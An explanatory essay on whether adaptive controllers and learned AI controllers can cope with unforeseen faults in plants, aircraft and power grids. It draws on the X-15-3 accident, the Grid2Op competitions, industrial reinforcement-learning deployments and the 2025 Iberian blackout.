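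*Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) reports more recent scores on this test. A network that was not adapted to the new mode scored 67.0 in mode 2 and 88.5 in mode 3, and averaged 79.2 over all six modes. Guessing among the 29 possible states would score about 3, so much of what the network had learned carried over. But a system that misidentifies a third of the faults in an unfamiliar mode could not safely act on its own diagnosis.

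This test is also easier than handling an unforeseen event, because the faults are familiar and only the mode is new. A network that can only output one of 29 known states will misclassify any new kind of fault, however well it has learned the others. Handling such a fault would first require detecting that it is new.

Some published results make diagnosis look more reliable than it is. Many studies use vibration to find faults in bearings, the parts that support a rotating shaft, and they often put recordings from the same bearing into both the training and the test data. A model can then identify the fault from features specific to that bearing. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024, only six of which split their data rigorously. In earlier studies, stricter splits reduced accuracy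 from nearly 100 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

Vieira and colleagues point out that keeping some bearings back for the test leaves fewer to learn from, which could by itself have caused those falls in accuracy. To check, they trained a model once and tested it both on bearings it had seen and on bearings it had not. It still did worse on the unseen ones, although they were on the same test rig, a much smaller change than most emergencies bring.

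### The case for broader training

If a model learns from enough different plants, faults and operating modes, many events that are new to one plant will fall within the range of the model's training data. In Ben-David's terms, broader training can make D smaller. Some of the same studies support this argument. Vieira and colleagues found that the number of different bearings in the training data was decisive for performance on new ones. Montesuma and colleagues found that training on several modes generally worked better than training on one, though it helped little when the single mode was very similar to the target.

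In *Generalist AI Control*, Agyei and Sarhadi (2026) trained one neural network on 314,630 demonstrations from 25 systems, including underwater vehicles, aircraft and chemical processes. In simulation, it performed about as well as controllers designed for each system separately, and it coped with noise, disturbances and actuator limits that had not occurred in training. But the network has to be given the identity of the system it is controlling, and it cannot control any system outside those 25. Handling new conditions in a familiar system is useful when a plant has a bad sensor, but it would not be enough if the plant began to behave like a different system.

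Engineers can also combine broad training with adjustment during use. In *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generalise across a continuous range of conditions, then updated it with incoming readings that it could classify reliably. The model outperformed existing methods on data from real gearboxes and motors.

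However, training a monitor on a wider range of conditions can make it worse at detecting faults. In *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a single monitor trained on three modes of an extended Tennessee Eastman plant detected faults less well than separate monitors for each mode, because it had learned to accept a wider range of behaviour as normal. Even the separate monitors averaged only 0.722 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

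Training also cannot cover every combination of faults. The 28 faults in the Tennessee Eastman test form 378 pairs and 3,276 groups of three. Across six operating modes, that is 19,656 cases of three simultaneous faults, before counting differences in severity or timing. Broad training can prepare a model for these combinations only if the model learns how each fault works and can combine that knowledge correctly, as the simulator crews did when they traced a leak through pipes they knew. A model that has only memorised the patterns of many faults would need examples of the combinations too. An effect like the xenon poisoning at Hanford would not have been in any training data assembled at the time.

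Tests that hold back whole faults, whole plants and whole combinations would give better evidence of which of these a model has learned than average accuracy over a large mixed test set. Preferably, people who did not build the model would choose what to hold back. A steady fall in errors on the withheld cases as the training data became more varied, with the total amount of data held constant, would be a good sign that variety itself was helping. The tests should also separate variables that always moved together in training, since two models that look equally good may differ only there. For example, Torrance suggests training the model on worn valves, leaking exchanger tubes and low steam flows one at a time, then testing it on all three at once.

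## Can a controller that adapts while it runs cope with change?

Engineers cannot train a controller on every combination of faults, but a controller might learn about a change after it happens. Hovakimyan, a control theorist at the University of Illinois, traces this idea to the autopilots of the early 1950s, which had to work over a wide range of altitudes and speeds. The same movement of the tail turns an aircraft sharply in dense air but hardly at all in thin air, so one fixed setting did not suit both. Engineers could use gain scheduling, which means working out settings for many flight conditions in advance and switching between them. With adaptive control, the controller instead measures its performance and adjusts its settings as it runs.

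### How an adaptive controller adjusts itself

In model-reference adaptive control, engineers first write down a reference model, a formula for how the plant should respond to a command. The controller compares the plant's output y with the model's output y_m and changes its settings to reduce the error, e = y − y_m. The MIT rule, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed in the late 1950s, gives the rate of change for a setting θ:

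dθ/dt = −γ e (∂e/∂θ)

Here ∂e/∂θ is how much the error changes when the setting changes, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. The rule moves θ in the direction that reduces e². Neural networks learn in much the same way during training.

Suppose a heater's controller multiplies each command r by θ, and the heater turns each unit of that signal into k degrees, so y = kθr. The reference model is y_m = r. At first k and θ are both 1 and the heater follows its commands exactly. Then k, the plant's gain, doubles to 2. The right setting is now 0.5, but the controller has no measurement of k. In this example ∂e/∂θ is kr, so engineers use the model's output, r, in its place and let γ absorb the unknown constant. With r = 1, γ = 0.2 and one update a minute, the controller subtracts 0.2 × e from θ each time:

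| Minute | θ | Output y | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 1.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 1.360 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 1.216 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.565 | 1.130 | 0.130 |

The error shrinks by 40 percent a minute and is below 1 percent of the command after ten minutes. The controller needs no information about what changed, but it doesn't identify the cause either, and the cause can matter. If the heater is fine but its temperature sensor has started to read double, the table looks the same, and the controller will halve the real temperature as it brings the reading back to normal.

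How well the rule works also depends on the command, and a value of γ that works well for small commands can be dangerous for large ones. If r is zero, θ doesn't change, because the controller learns nothing from a plant it isn't moving. If r is 3, each correction to θ is nine times as large relative to the mistake, so the controller overshoots and the error grows 2.6-fold with every update.

The most serious failure comes when the plant's response changes direction. In a furnace that is short of air, extra fuel can lower the temperature instead of raising it. A controller that uses this rule would keep adding fuel as the temperature fell. The adjustment works for a change in the size of k because the engineers already knew the equation's form and the sign of k.

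### The last flight of the X-15-3

The X-15, a rocket aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, was a severe test for an adaptive controller. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for the tail surfaces to push against. The third X-15 had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised its gain (how far it moved the tail for a given error) until the system began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation small. This gave the strongest control that was stable at each moment, without measuring the air.

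The adaptive controller worked well for most of 65 flights. Its designers did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately, and it coped when engineers coated one side of the tail with half an inch of experimental material. NASA considered it better than the fixed-gain controllers in the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere. Pilots generally did not notice when an electronic component failed, partly because the controller changed its gain to compensate. This helped in flight, but it also hid the failures, a problem Bainbridge later warned about.

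The gain changer relied on one measurement, the size of the oscillation within a narrow band of frequencies. Electrical noise or a burst of pilot activity could register as oscillation and lower the gain when the pilot needed it. Very large signals pushed the electronics to their limits, which masked the oscillation, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. The aircraft also used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so a violent correction in pitch could leave them unable to control roll. Pilots had briefly lost control of roll this way on two flights.

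On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft's 65th mission. Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline of the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for a computer and his instruments. While rocking the wings for an experiment, he exceeded the planned angle, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. Ground control kept telling him that he looked good. At 10:34:01 he reported that he was in a spin.

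About half a minute later the aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Within seconds the adaptive controller went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the tail surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

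Barshi and colleagues blame the electrical disturbance, not the controller, for starting the emergency, and they think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. But they conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Adams was supposed to switch the adaptive controller off when he took over with a separate manual stick, and the evidence suggests that he forgot. Switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation.

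*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) examined how the aircraft and its controller might have interacted, and how a modern design would differ. Their earlier paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the aircraft and controller, representing the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and fell into a spin, and the controller's gain began to cycle. Unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one did not rock its wings excessively and never recovered from its spin.

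They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller. It combined settings worked out in advance for many flight conditions with an adaptive part that corrected them. When a control surface reached the end of its travel, the controller calculated how much of the error was due to that limit and adapted only to the rest, so the limit did not lead it to make the wrong corrections. Under the same simulated failure, the aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre.

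Dydek and colleagues concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but one reconstructed failure can't support so broad a claim. Their equations included a term for lost control effectiveness and the exact limits of the actuators, and they knew which failure to model because the accident had already happened. The comparison is good evidence that designers can fix a known weakness of adaptation, but weak evidence about how the controller would handle the next failure, whose mechanism the equations may not include.

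### Dynamics that the model leaves out

By 1980, theorists had proofs that certain adaptive controllers were stable. A simple case shows how these work. Let θ* be the right setting, and suppose the error follows de/dt = −ae + k(θ − θ*)r, where a and k are positive. Define a quantity V that combines the error with the mistake in the setting:

V = ½e² + (k/2γ)(θ − θ*)²

If the controller uses the rule dθ/dt = −γre, the terms containing θ cancel, and dV/dt = −ae². This means V can never increase, so neither the error nor the mistake in the setting can grow without limit, however fast the controller adapts. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov invented this kind of proof in the 1890s.

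The stability proofs hold only if the equation for the error describes the plant completely, but real equipment has small extra lags and vibrations that engineers leave out of their models. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these unmodelled dynamics could destabilise controllers that had been proven stable.

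Rohrs and colleagues used the example of a plant that responds to its input with a lag of one second. If that were the only lag, a controller could raise its feedback gain without limit and the plant would just settle faster. They then added two much shorter lags, of about a fifteenth of a second each, which an engineer might reasonably ignore. With these, the plant becomes unstable once the feedback gain passes about 17. A fixed controller with a gain of 3 stays well below that limit, but an adaptive controller's gain can drift towards it.

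The drift occurs because these rules multiply the error by another signal and add up the result over time. If both signals contain a wave of the same frequency, such as 0.1 sin ωt and sin ωt, their product averages 0.05 instead of zero. With γ = 1, the setting moves by 0.05 a second for as long as the waves last. A gain of 3 that drifts upward at this rate reaches 17 in less than five minutes. Rohrs and colleagues proved that this part of the controller has infinite gain, so a small, steady input can produce an output that grows without limit.

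Rohrs and colleagues identified two ways this could happen in practice. A command might vary at a frequency that the plant cannot follow as the model does, or a disturbance of any frequency, even a constant one, might persist. Since every plant has some unmodelled dynamics and some disturbance, they concluded that the published algorithms were likely to become unstable if engineers used them as written. They acknowledged that enough slow variation in the commands could keep the settings from drifting, but warned that the margin might be extremely small. Adapting slowly does not guarantee stability either. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe an instability of slow adaptation that small neglected lags can also cause.

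Later designers added restraints on adaptation. With a dead zone, the controller stops adapting while the error is no larger than the expected noise. Leakage pulls each setting gently back towards a default. Projection keeps the settings within fixed bounds. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used projection in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to obtain guarantees despite unmodelled dynamics, for linear plants whose full state is measurable. Engineers have to supply the noise level, the default or the bounds, and a change in the plant can make any of them wrong.

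NASA used several of these restraints on the Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis Moon missions. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, explain that an ordinary controller does most of the work and an adaptive part multiplies its commands by a number k. In simplified form, k follows

(1/c) dk/dt = K_e y_e − K_s y_s − (k − 1)

where c, K_e and K_s are constants. The first term raises k when the rocket responds too sluggishly compared with the reference model. The second lowers k when there is rapid oscillation in the commands, an idea that the designers took from the X-15 era. The last term is leakage, which returns k to 1 when neither of the others is active. In an early version, k could never go below 0.5 or above 2.

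This controller is meant for conditions outside the design envelope. VanZwieten and colleagues cite the loss of a Conestoga rocket in 1995 as an example. Its engineers had the wrong frequency for the bending of its body, so the control system amplified the vibration until the steering ran out of hydraulic fluid. A mechanism that lowered the gain might have saved the rocket. In simulations of the Space Launch System, adaptation increased the error in gain that the controller could tolerate by an average of 5 decibels, a factor of about 1.8. An F/A-18 fighter also flew 95 test trajectories under the Space Launch System's control software.

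The rocket first flew on 16 November 2022, and k mostly stayed within 10 percent of 1. It moved further in yaw as the boosters burned out, which the engineers expected, and was more active in roll than they expected, probably because of friction in the engine bearings. The flight showed that the adaptive part does no harm when the rocket behaves normally. No emergency occurred, so the evidence that the adaptive part can handle one still comes from simulation and the aircraft tests.

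### Learning means disturbing the plant

A controller that holds a plant steady learns little about it, so the engineers at the Queensland sugar mill had to disturb their plant on purpose. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, analysed this problem in 1960 and called it dual control. Every action both steers the plant and provides information about it, but the action that steers best is seldom the one that provides the most information.

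Suppose a controller has to raise a temperature by 10 degrees by opening a steam valve. It estimates that each percent of opening adds 2 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2, so the variance of the estimate is 4. If it opens the valve by u percent, the expected squared error (apart from measurement noise) is

(10 − 2u)² + 4u²

The first term is the error if the estimate is right, and the second is the penalty for uncertainty about it. Their sum, the expected squared error, is lowest at u = 2.5 percent, where it is 50. It is 100 at u = 5 percent, the value based on the estimate alone.

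But the larger move is more informative. If the temperature readings have a noise variance of 25, the standard formula for combining evidence gives a new variance P from 1/P = 1/4 + u²/25. The cautious move reduces the variance from 4 to 2, and the bold move reduces it to 0.8. The lower variance would improve every later decision, but the bold move could also wreck the plant. If each percent really adds 6 degrees, the cautious move overshoots the target by 5 degrees and the bold move by 20.

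After a sudden change, a cautious controller learns more slowly just when its knowledge has become unreliable, because it makes smaller moves. If the variance rises to 12, the best immediate move shrinks to 1.25 percent. Feldbaum showed that in principle one can calculate the ideal balance by working backwards through every possible future state of the plant and of the controller's knowledge, but the number of these states grows so quickly that exact solutions exist only for very small problems. In practice, engineers add small test signals or schedule a separate experiment, and neither is attractive when a plant is already not running properly.

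### What limits on exploration require

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty more severely, because the program must sometimes try actions that turn out to be bad. Safe reinforcement learning methods restrict these trials. One approach is to reward good performance while capping the average number of violations. That works for harm such as wear, but a program can stay under the cap and still cause a disaster. A cap of one violation per thousand runs is also hard to enforce in a new situation, because the program has to estimate how often an action leads to a violation before trying that action.

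A stricter approach is to start from settings known to be safe and expand outwards. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) does this by assuming a known limit on how much the safety measurement can change for a given change in the settings. Suppose the pressure in a vessel must not exceed 10 bar, and engineers know that opening a valve by 1 percentage point never adds more than 0.5 bar. If the pressure is 8 bar with the valve 50 percent open, the program can safely open it to 54 percent. It does so and measures only 8.4 bar, which means it can safely go to 57.2 percent. It can keep expanding the range this way without risking the limit.

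The guarantee depends on the figure of 0.5 bar per percent being right. If a blocked outlet raises the true figure to 1 bar per percent, the step from 54 to 57.2 percent takes the vessel to 11.6 bar, even though the program followed its safety rule. Better statistics would not help, because the records from before the blockage supported the old figure.

Engineers can also put a safety filter between the learning program and the plant. Before each action, the filter uses a model to check whether a backup controller could still bring the plant to a safe state afterwards. If not, it substitutes the backup's action. Safety then doesn't depend on how experienced the learning program is, but the filter needs a model that is accurate near the limits, a bound on the possible disturbances, and a backup that works. A power grid has no safe halt, so its backup would have to keep it running from any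 state the filter allows, and building such a backup means solving much of the original problem.

### Learned controllers in working plants

Companies have used reinforcement learning and related methods to control real equipment. In January and February 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the chemical company JSR ran a learned controller for 35 days on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had been setting the valves by hand because conventional controllers could not keep the liquid levels right while making good use of waste heat. According to Yokogawa, the learned controller kept the product within specification through rain and snow. It had been trained on a simulator, and engineers had checked it against past operating data before connecting it. The natural fallback was for operators to set the valves by hand again.

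The plant now belongs to ENEOS Materials, which adopted the controller permanently in March 2023 after about a year of use. Yokogawa reported that the plant used about 40 percent less steam than under manual control. The same control model went back into service after a maintenance shutdown, which suggests that the finished controller tolerated modest changes in the plant. This is little evidence, however, that a controller can learn while it runs. In 2025, Yokogawa reported that Aramco had deployed several controllers of this type at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they reduced the use of steam and of the chemical that removes acid gases by 10 to 15 percent.

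The cooling system in Google's data centres is closer to a case of continued learning. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes a DeepMind system that took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the settings with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints. Energy savings rose from about 12 percent to about 30 percent over nine months as the system gathered more data.

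DeepMind put several safeguards around this learning. The system discarded actions whose outcome it could not predict with confidence, the data centre's local controls checked every instruction, and operators could take over at any time. If the AI had to stop, the cooling switched to ordinary rule-based control. DeepMind also deliberately confined the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment could handle, giving up some savings for reliability. The system did learn from one particular installation, but only within limits that people had set.

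The method was later tried outside Google. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reported trials of about three months in two buildings, run with the equipment maker Trane. The program controlled each building's chilled-water plant and retrained on new data during the trials. It saved about 9 percent of the energy in one building and 13 percent in the other, compared with the existing rule-based controls, which also served as the fallback. Jim Gao, who had led the data-centre work at DeepMind, co-founded Phaidra, which now sells learning controllers for data centres.

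Other developers avoid exploration altogether. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan and colleagues trained a controller on a data centre's historical records and built some physics into its model to compensate for gaps in the records. Over 2,000 hours of tests in a working data centre, it reduced cooling energy by 14 to 21 percent without violating a constraint. This approach is a good answer to the warning that offline learning exploits value that does not exist, at least for equipment with decent records and well-understood physics.

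All these results concern efficiency in ordinary operation, where weather, seasons, computing loads and equipment fouling vary. A controller that copes with these changes for a year is useful. But by the rule of three, a year without a serious failure supports only the claim that such failures happen less than three times a year on average, and only in similar conditions. None of the developers reported deliberately introducing a fault new to the controller, or a combination of faults, and leaving the controller to handle it.

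These deployments also succeed partly because their fallbacks were already good enough. If the AI is switched off, a data centre uses more electricity, and operators take back control of a distillation column. Liu and colleagues propose a more ambitious agent for industrial control, with continual improvement from operating data as a core principle, but their demonstration with coloured lights did not test that principle. An agent that kept changing would also have to retain its earlier skills, and each new version would need approval. If it replaced the operators, it would need a fallback for events in which the ordinary controls also fail, as they did at Fukushima Daini.

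## Can simulation supply the experience a system has never had?

In a simulator, a learning program can make mistakes that would wreck a real plant and face faults the plant has never had. Yokogawa's controller learned to run a distillation column this way before engineers connected it to the real one. Power grids are a harder test because they cannot be halted safely, but engineers have spent decades building good simulators of them.

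### Relieving an overloaded line

Electricity divides among all available routes according to their impedance, which is their opposition to alternating current. If a line carries too much for too long, protective equipment disconnects it. The power then shifts to the remaining lines, which may overload in turn.

A control-room operator has to act before that happens. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from a US energy laboratory, describes the work using Klein's recognition-primed decision model. The operator sees an alarm, works out what could fail next, recalls a similar case, tests a response in a simulation and then issues instructions.

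One remedy is redispatch, which means having some power stations produce more and others less, but it is expensive. Switching costs almost nothing. Suppose two generators of 150 megawatts each, at the same substation, supply a city over lines A and B. Line A has half the impedance of line B, so it carries 200 megawatts and line B carries 100. If line A can safely carry only 180, the operator can split the substation so that each generator feeds one line. Each line then carries 150 megawatts, but a fault on either line now cuts off a generator.

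Switching is difficult because there are so many possible arrangements. In a substation with two busbars (the metal bars that join the equipment), each line, generator or load can connect to either bar. With n connections there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ arrangements, since swapping the two bars changes nothing. Six connections give 32 arrangements, and 15 give 16,384. The total for a grid is the product of the numbers for each substation, and a change at one substation can alter power flows far away.

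### The power network competitions

RTE, which runs the French transmission network, created the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions to interest machine-learning researchers in this problem, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020). The first competition, in 2019, used a network with only 20 lines. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a much harder round that attracted more than 300 participants at the NeurIPS conference in 2020.

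The competitors' programs ran a grid in a simulator called Grid2Op. Every five simulated minutes, a program received the flow on every line and the supply and demand at every point, and chose what to do. It could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions, or nearly 5 billion sequences of two, and could also adjust the generators. Grid2Op then solved the power-flow equations to find the next state, and disconnected any line that had been overloaded for too long. Before acting, a program could test an action on the current state, but it had no information about future demand or faults. Each run lasted a week, or 2,016 steps, and ended early if any customer lost power.

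The organisers scored each program on 24 undisclosed weeks. For each week, a program received −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing as well as a program that never acted, and 80 for completing the week. It could earn up to 20 more points by reducing operating costs, but no program earned any of them.

The competition had two tracks. On the robustness track, an opponent program disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. On the adaptability track, teams trained their programs on five energy mixes, with between 10 and 30 percent renewable energy, and the organisers tested the programs on mixes they had not seen. The training data covered hundreds of simulated years, far longer than any operator's career.

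A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, with no background in power systems, won both tracks, scoring 59.26 for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability. The team used simple expert programs to narrow the choice to 1,000 actions, then trained a neural network to choose among them. In the last stage of training, which was evolutionary, the computer tried many variations of the network's weights and favoured those that kept the grid running longest. This stage raised the score by about 10 points.

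Huawei's team came second in robustness. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the team trained a network by imitation and used it as the starting point for reinforcement learning. Marot and colleagues report that the network first scored about 40, slightly less than the expert program it copied, and that reinforcement learning then raised its score to close to 50.

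Learning's contribution on the adaptability track is less clear. The runner-up scored 49.32, less than two points behind Baidu, with a program that had learned nothing and instead simulated 200 preselected switching actions to find one that worked. All the learned programs in the top ten also simulated their best candidates before acting because, according to Marot and colleagues, the teams did not entirely trust the networks' decisions, so the networks' experience was useful mainly for choosing which actions to simulate.

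On the robustness track, there were 9 weeks out of 24 that none of the leading programs completed. Nearly all were in winter, when high demand loads the lines heavily. The adaptability track had 7 such weeks, all with either 27 or 32 percent renewable energy. Marot and colleagues note that 32 percent was just outside the training range and that the programs had difficulty extrapolating. But 27 percent was inside the range, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Some weeks may have been impossible to complete, but nobody can tell, because there are too many combinations to work out the best possible response.

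Marot and colleagues found that training against an opponent made programs more robust. But the opponent could only disconnect lines, so the type of fault was always predictable, even though its time and place were not.

The European project AI4REALNET extends this work to other networks. *AI for the operation of critical infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's plan to train AI in Grid2Op, a railway simulator called Flatland and an air traffic simulator called BlueSky. The project aims to develop both AI that assists operators and autonomous AI that works under human supervision.

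One example of this assistance is GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues describe in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the human operator. This is a sensible way to use a program trained in simulation, because the human operator may know something about the grid that the simulator leaves out.

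### Randomised simulation and digital twins

The adaptability track was a simple form of randomised simulation, in which a program trains on many slightly different versions of a plant. Engineers list the quantities they are unsure of, such as friction in a valve or delay in a sensor, and choose a plausible range for each. At the start of every training run, the computer draws new values from these ranges. The program does not receive these values, so it has to find a way of acting that works across the whole range.

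If the program can remember earlier events in a run, it can also learn to test the plant. Suppose it has to raise a temperature by 10 degrees, and each percent of valve opening adds between 1 and 4 degrees, depending on the run. If it opens the valve by 1 percent and measures a rise of 3 degrees, it can infer that it needs about another 2.3 percent. Programs that test first score better over thousands of runs, so training reinforces the habit. This is a practical answer to Feldbaum's problem of dual control, because the program learns how to explore before it reaches the real plant.

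The ranges still have to include the real values. If each of 20 ranges has a 95 percent chance of doing so, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 do is only about 36 percent. Wider ranges help, but they can make the program too cautious in ordinary conditions. Randomisation also varies only the quantities the engineers listed. If extra fuel always heats the furnace in the simulator, no choice of numbers will prepare the program for a furnace short of air.

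A digital twin is a simulation of one particular plant that engineers keep up to date with measurements from that plant. They start with a model based on the plant's design. A computer gives the model the same inputs as the real plant, compares its predictions with the sensor readings, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the difference. Operators, or an AI system, can then test an action on the twin before trying it on the plant.

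A twin can therefore follow some kinds of drift and incorporate some of a plant's accumulated experience, but it learns from the same incomplete records as any other model. A twin of the Torrance refinery would not have revealed the worn slide valve unless some measurement had shown the leak.

A simulator can differ from the real plant in several ways, which need different remedies. Better measurements or randomisation can deal with wrong parameter values. If the simulator shows the program more than it would see in operation, as Grid2Op did by showing the whole state of the grid, engineers can add noise, delays and missing readings. A missing mechanism can be added only if somebody thinks of it. A learning program can make the gap between simulator and plant worse by finding actions that work only because of an error in the simulator.

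### The Iberian blackout

Marot and colleagues attribute blackouts to overloaded lines disconnecting one after another, a process that Grid2Op reproduces. Real grids do fail this way. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, reports in *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) that a broken wire disconnected a major line, generation then fell unexpectedly, and overloads grew elsewhere.

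The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was different, because the voltage was too high and many lines were carrying little power. An expert panel of 49 members investigated it. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's media briefing, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
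| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Low loading can raise the voltage because of reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. A surplus of it raises the voltage. A long line both produces and absorbs reactive power, and the surplus is roughly

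Q = BV² − XI²

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are properties of the line. Suppose a line produces 100 units and also absorbs 100. If the current halves and the voltage stays the same, the line absorbs only 25 units, which leaves a surplus of 75.

Earlier that day, power had swung back and forth across the European grid. The Spanish and French operators damped these oscillations with an agreed procedure that also reduced the loading on the lines. As a result, the voltage rose but stayed within the permitted range. Spain's operators could absorb reactive power with large coils called shunt reactors, but they had disconnected some of these during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32, about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

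Most of Spain's renewable generators could not help because they ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output. A solar farm that absorbs 10 units of reactive power at full output absorbs 5 at half output and none once it disconnects, however high the voltage is. Some conventional power stations also followed their reactive power targets less closely than the rules required.

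High voltage made generators disconnect, which stopped them absorbing reactive power and raised the voltage further. The permitted range for Spain's 400-kilovolt grid went up to 435 kilovolts, and Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440. The automatic defence plan then cut off customers, which is the right response to a shortage of generation but did not fix the high voltage. Cutting demand can raise the voltage further by reducing the load on the lines.

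The blackout of 28 April 2025, like the explosion at Torrance, seems to have been a new combination of known faults. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes it as the first in Continental Europe to involve a cascade of generators disconnecting as the voltage rose. But Power Magazine reports that disconnections caused by high voltage had been increasing in Spain from 2021 to 2023. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, notes that Spain had for years required renewable plants to be capable of controlling voltage, but had not used that capability. In slides published by EPRG (2026), an energy research group at Cambridge, the engineer Janusz Bialek argues that the rise in voltage was not unexpected.

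The competition simulator could not have generated the Spanish cascade. The cascade took 24 seconds, less than a tenth of one Grid2Op step, and the rules that Marot and colleagues describe do not include generators that disconnect at high voltage. The competing teams also set their programs to do nothing unless a line was close to its limit. With so many lines lightly loaded, these programs would probably have done nothing. This is an inference from the competition's rules, since nobody ran the programs on the Spanish grid.

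More detailed simulators can represent what happened. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduces the cascade on a standard test network, using equations for how generators and voltages change over time. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the expert panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. But these simulations came after the event, when engineers knew which mechanisms to include. The same was true when engineers simulated the last flight of the X-15-3.

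It is harder to say whether engineers could have found the cascade in advance. Spain already used simulations to plan for voltage problems and oscillations, but EPRI notes that such simulations depend on accurate models. The panel found that many generators' protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. A simulation that assumed the correct settings could have shown those generators still running after the real ones had disconnected. Even afterwards, investigators could not identify the causes of some disconnections because fault records were missing, according to WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026).

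A broader search might have found it. Suppose such a cascade needs six conditions, including switched-off reactors and badly set protection, and each occurs independently in one in ten random runs. All six would then occur together about once in a million runs. Fast computers could do that many, and an opponent program that looked for weak points could find the combination sooner. But the simulator would first have to include high-voltage disconnections and allow for settings that differ from the official ones.

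### When the other operators use AI too

Simulators usually leave out other AI systems as well. RAND, an American research organisation, reported that a simulated grid began to perform worse as more of its operators used AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) describe their method in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*.

Their model is a game between generators, which choose how much power to produce, and companies that choose how much to take for their customers. The grid's score is the customers' benefit minus the cost of generation and a large penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand. At each step, the computer picks one of these operators at random to make a new choice. The operator chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(Tu), where u is the operator's payoff from that option and T sets how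 strongly it prefers better options, so it usually chooses well but sometimes makes a mistake.

Operators with AI could choose any of their options, while the others could make only small changes. Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each level of adoption. With one or three AI operators of each type, the average final score was about −15,000. With six or more of each type, a growing number of runs fell to about −4.5 million and stayed there. An AI operator's rare mistakes could be very large, and the next operator often could not compensate for them. The operators limited to small changes acted as a buffer.

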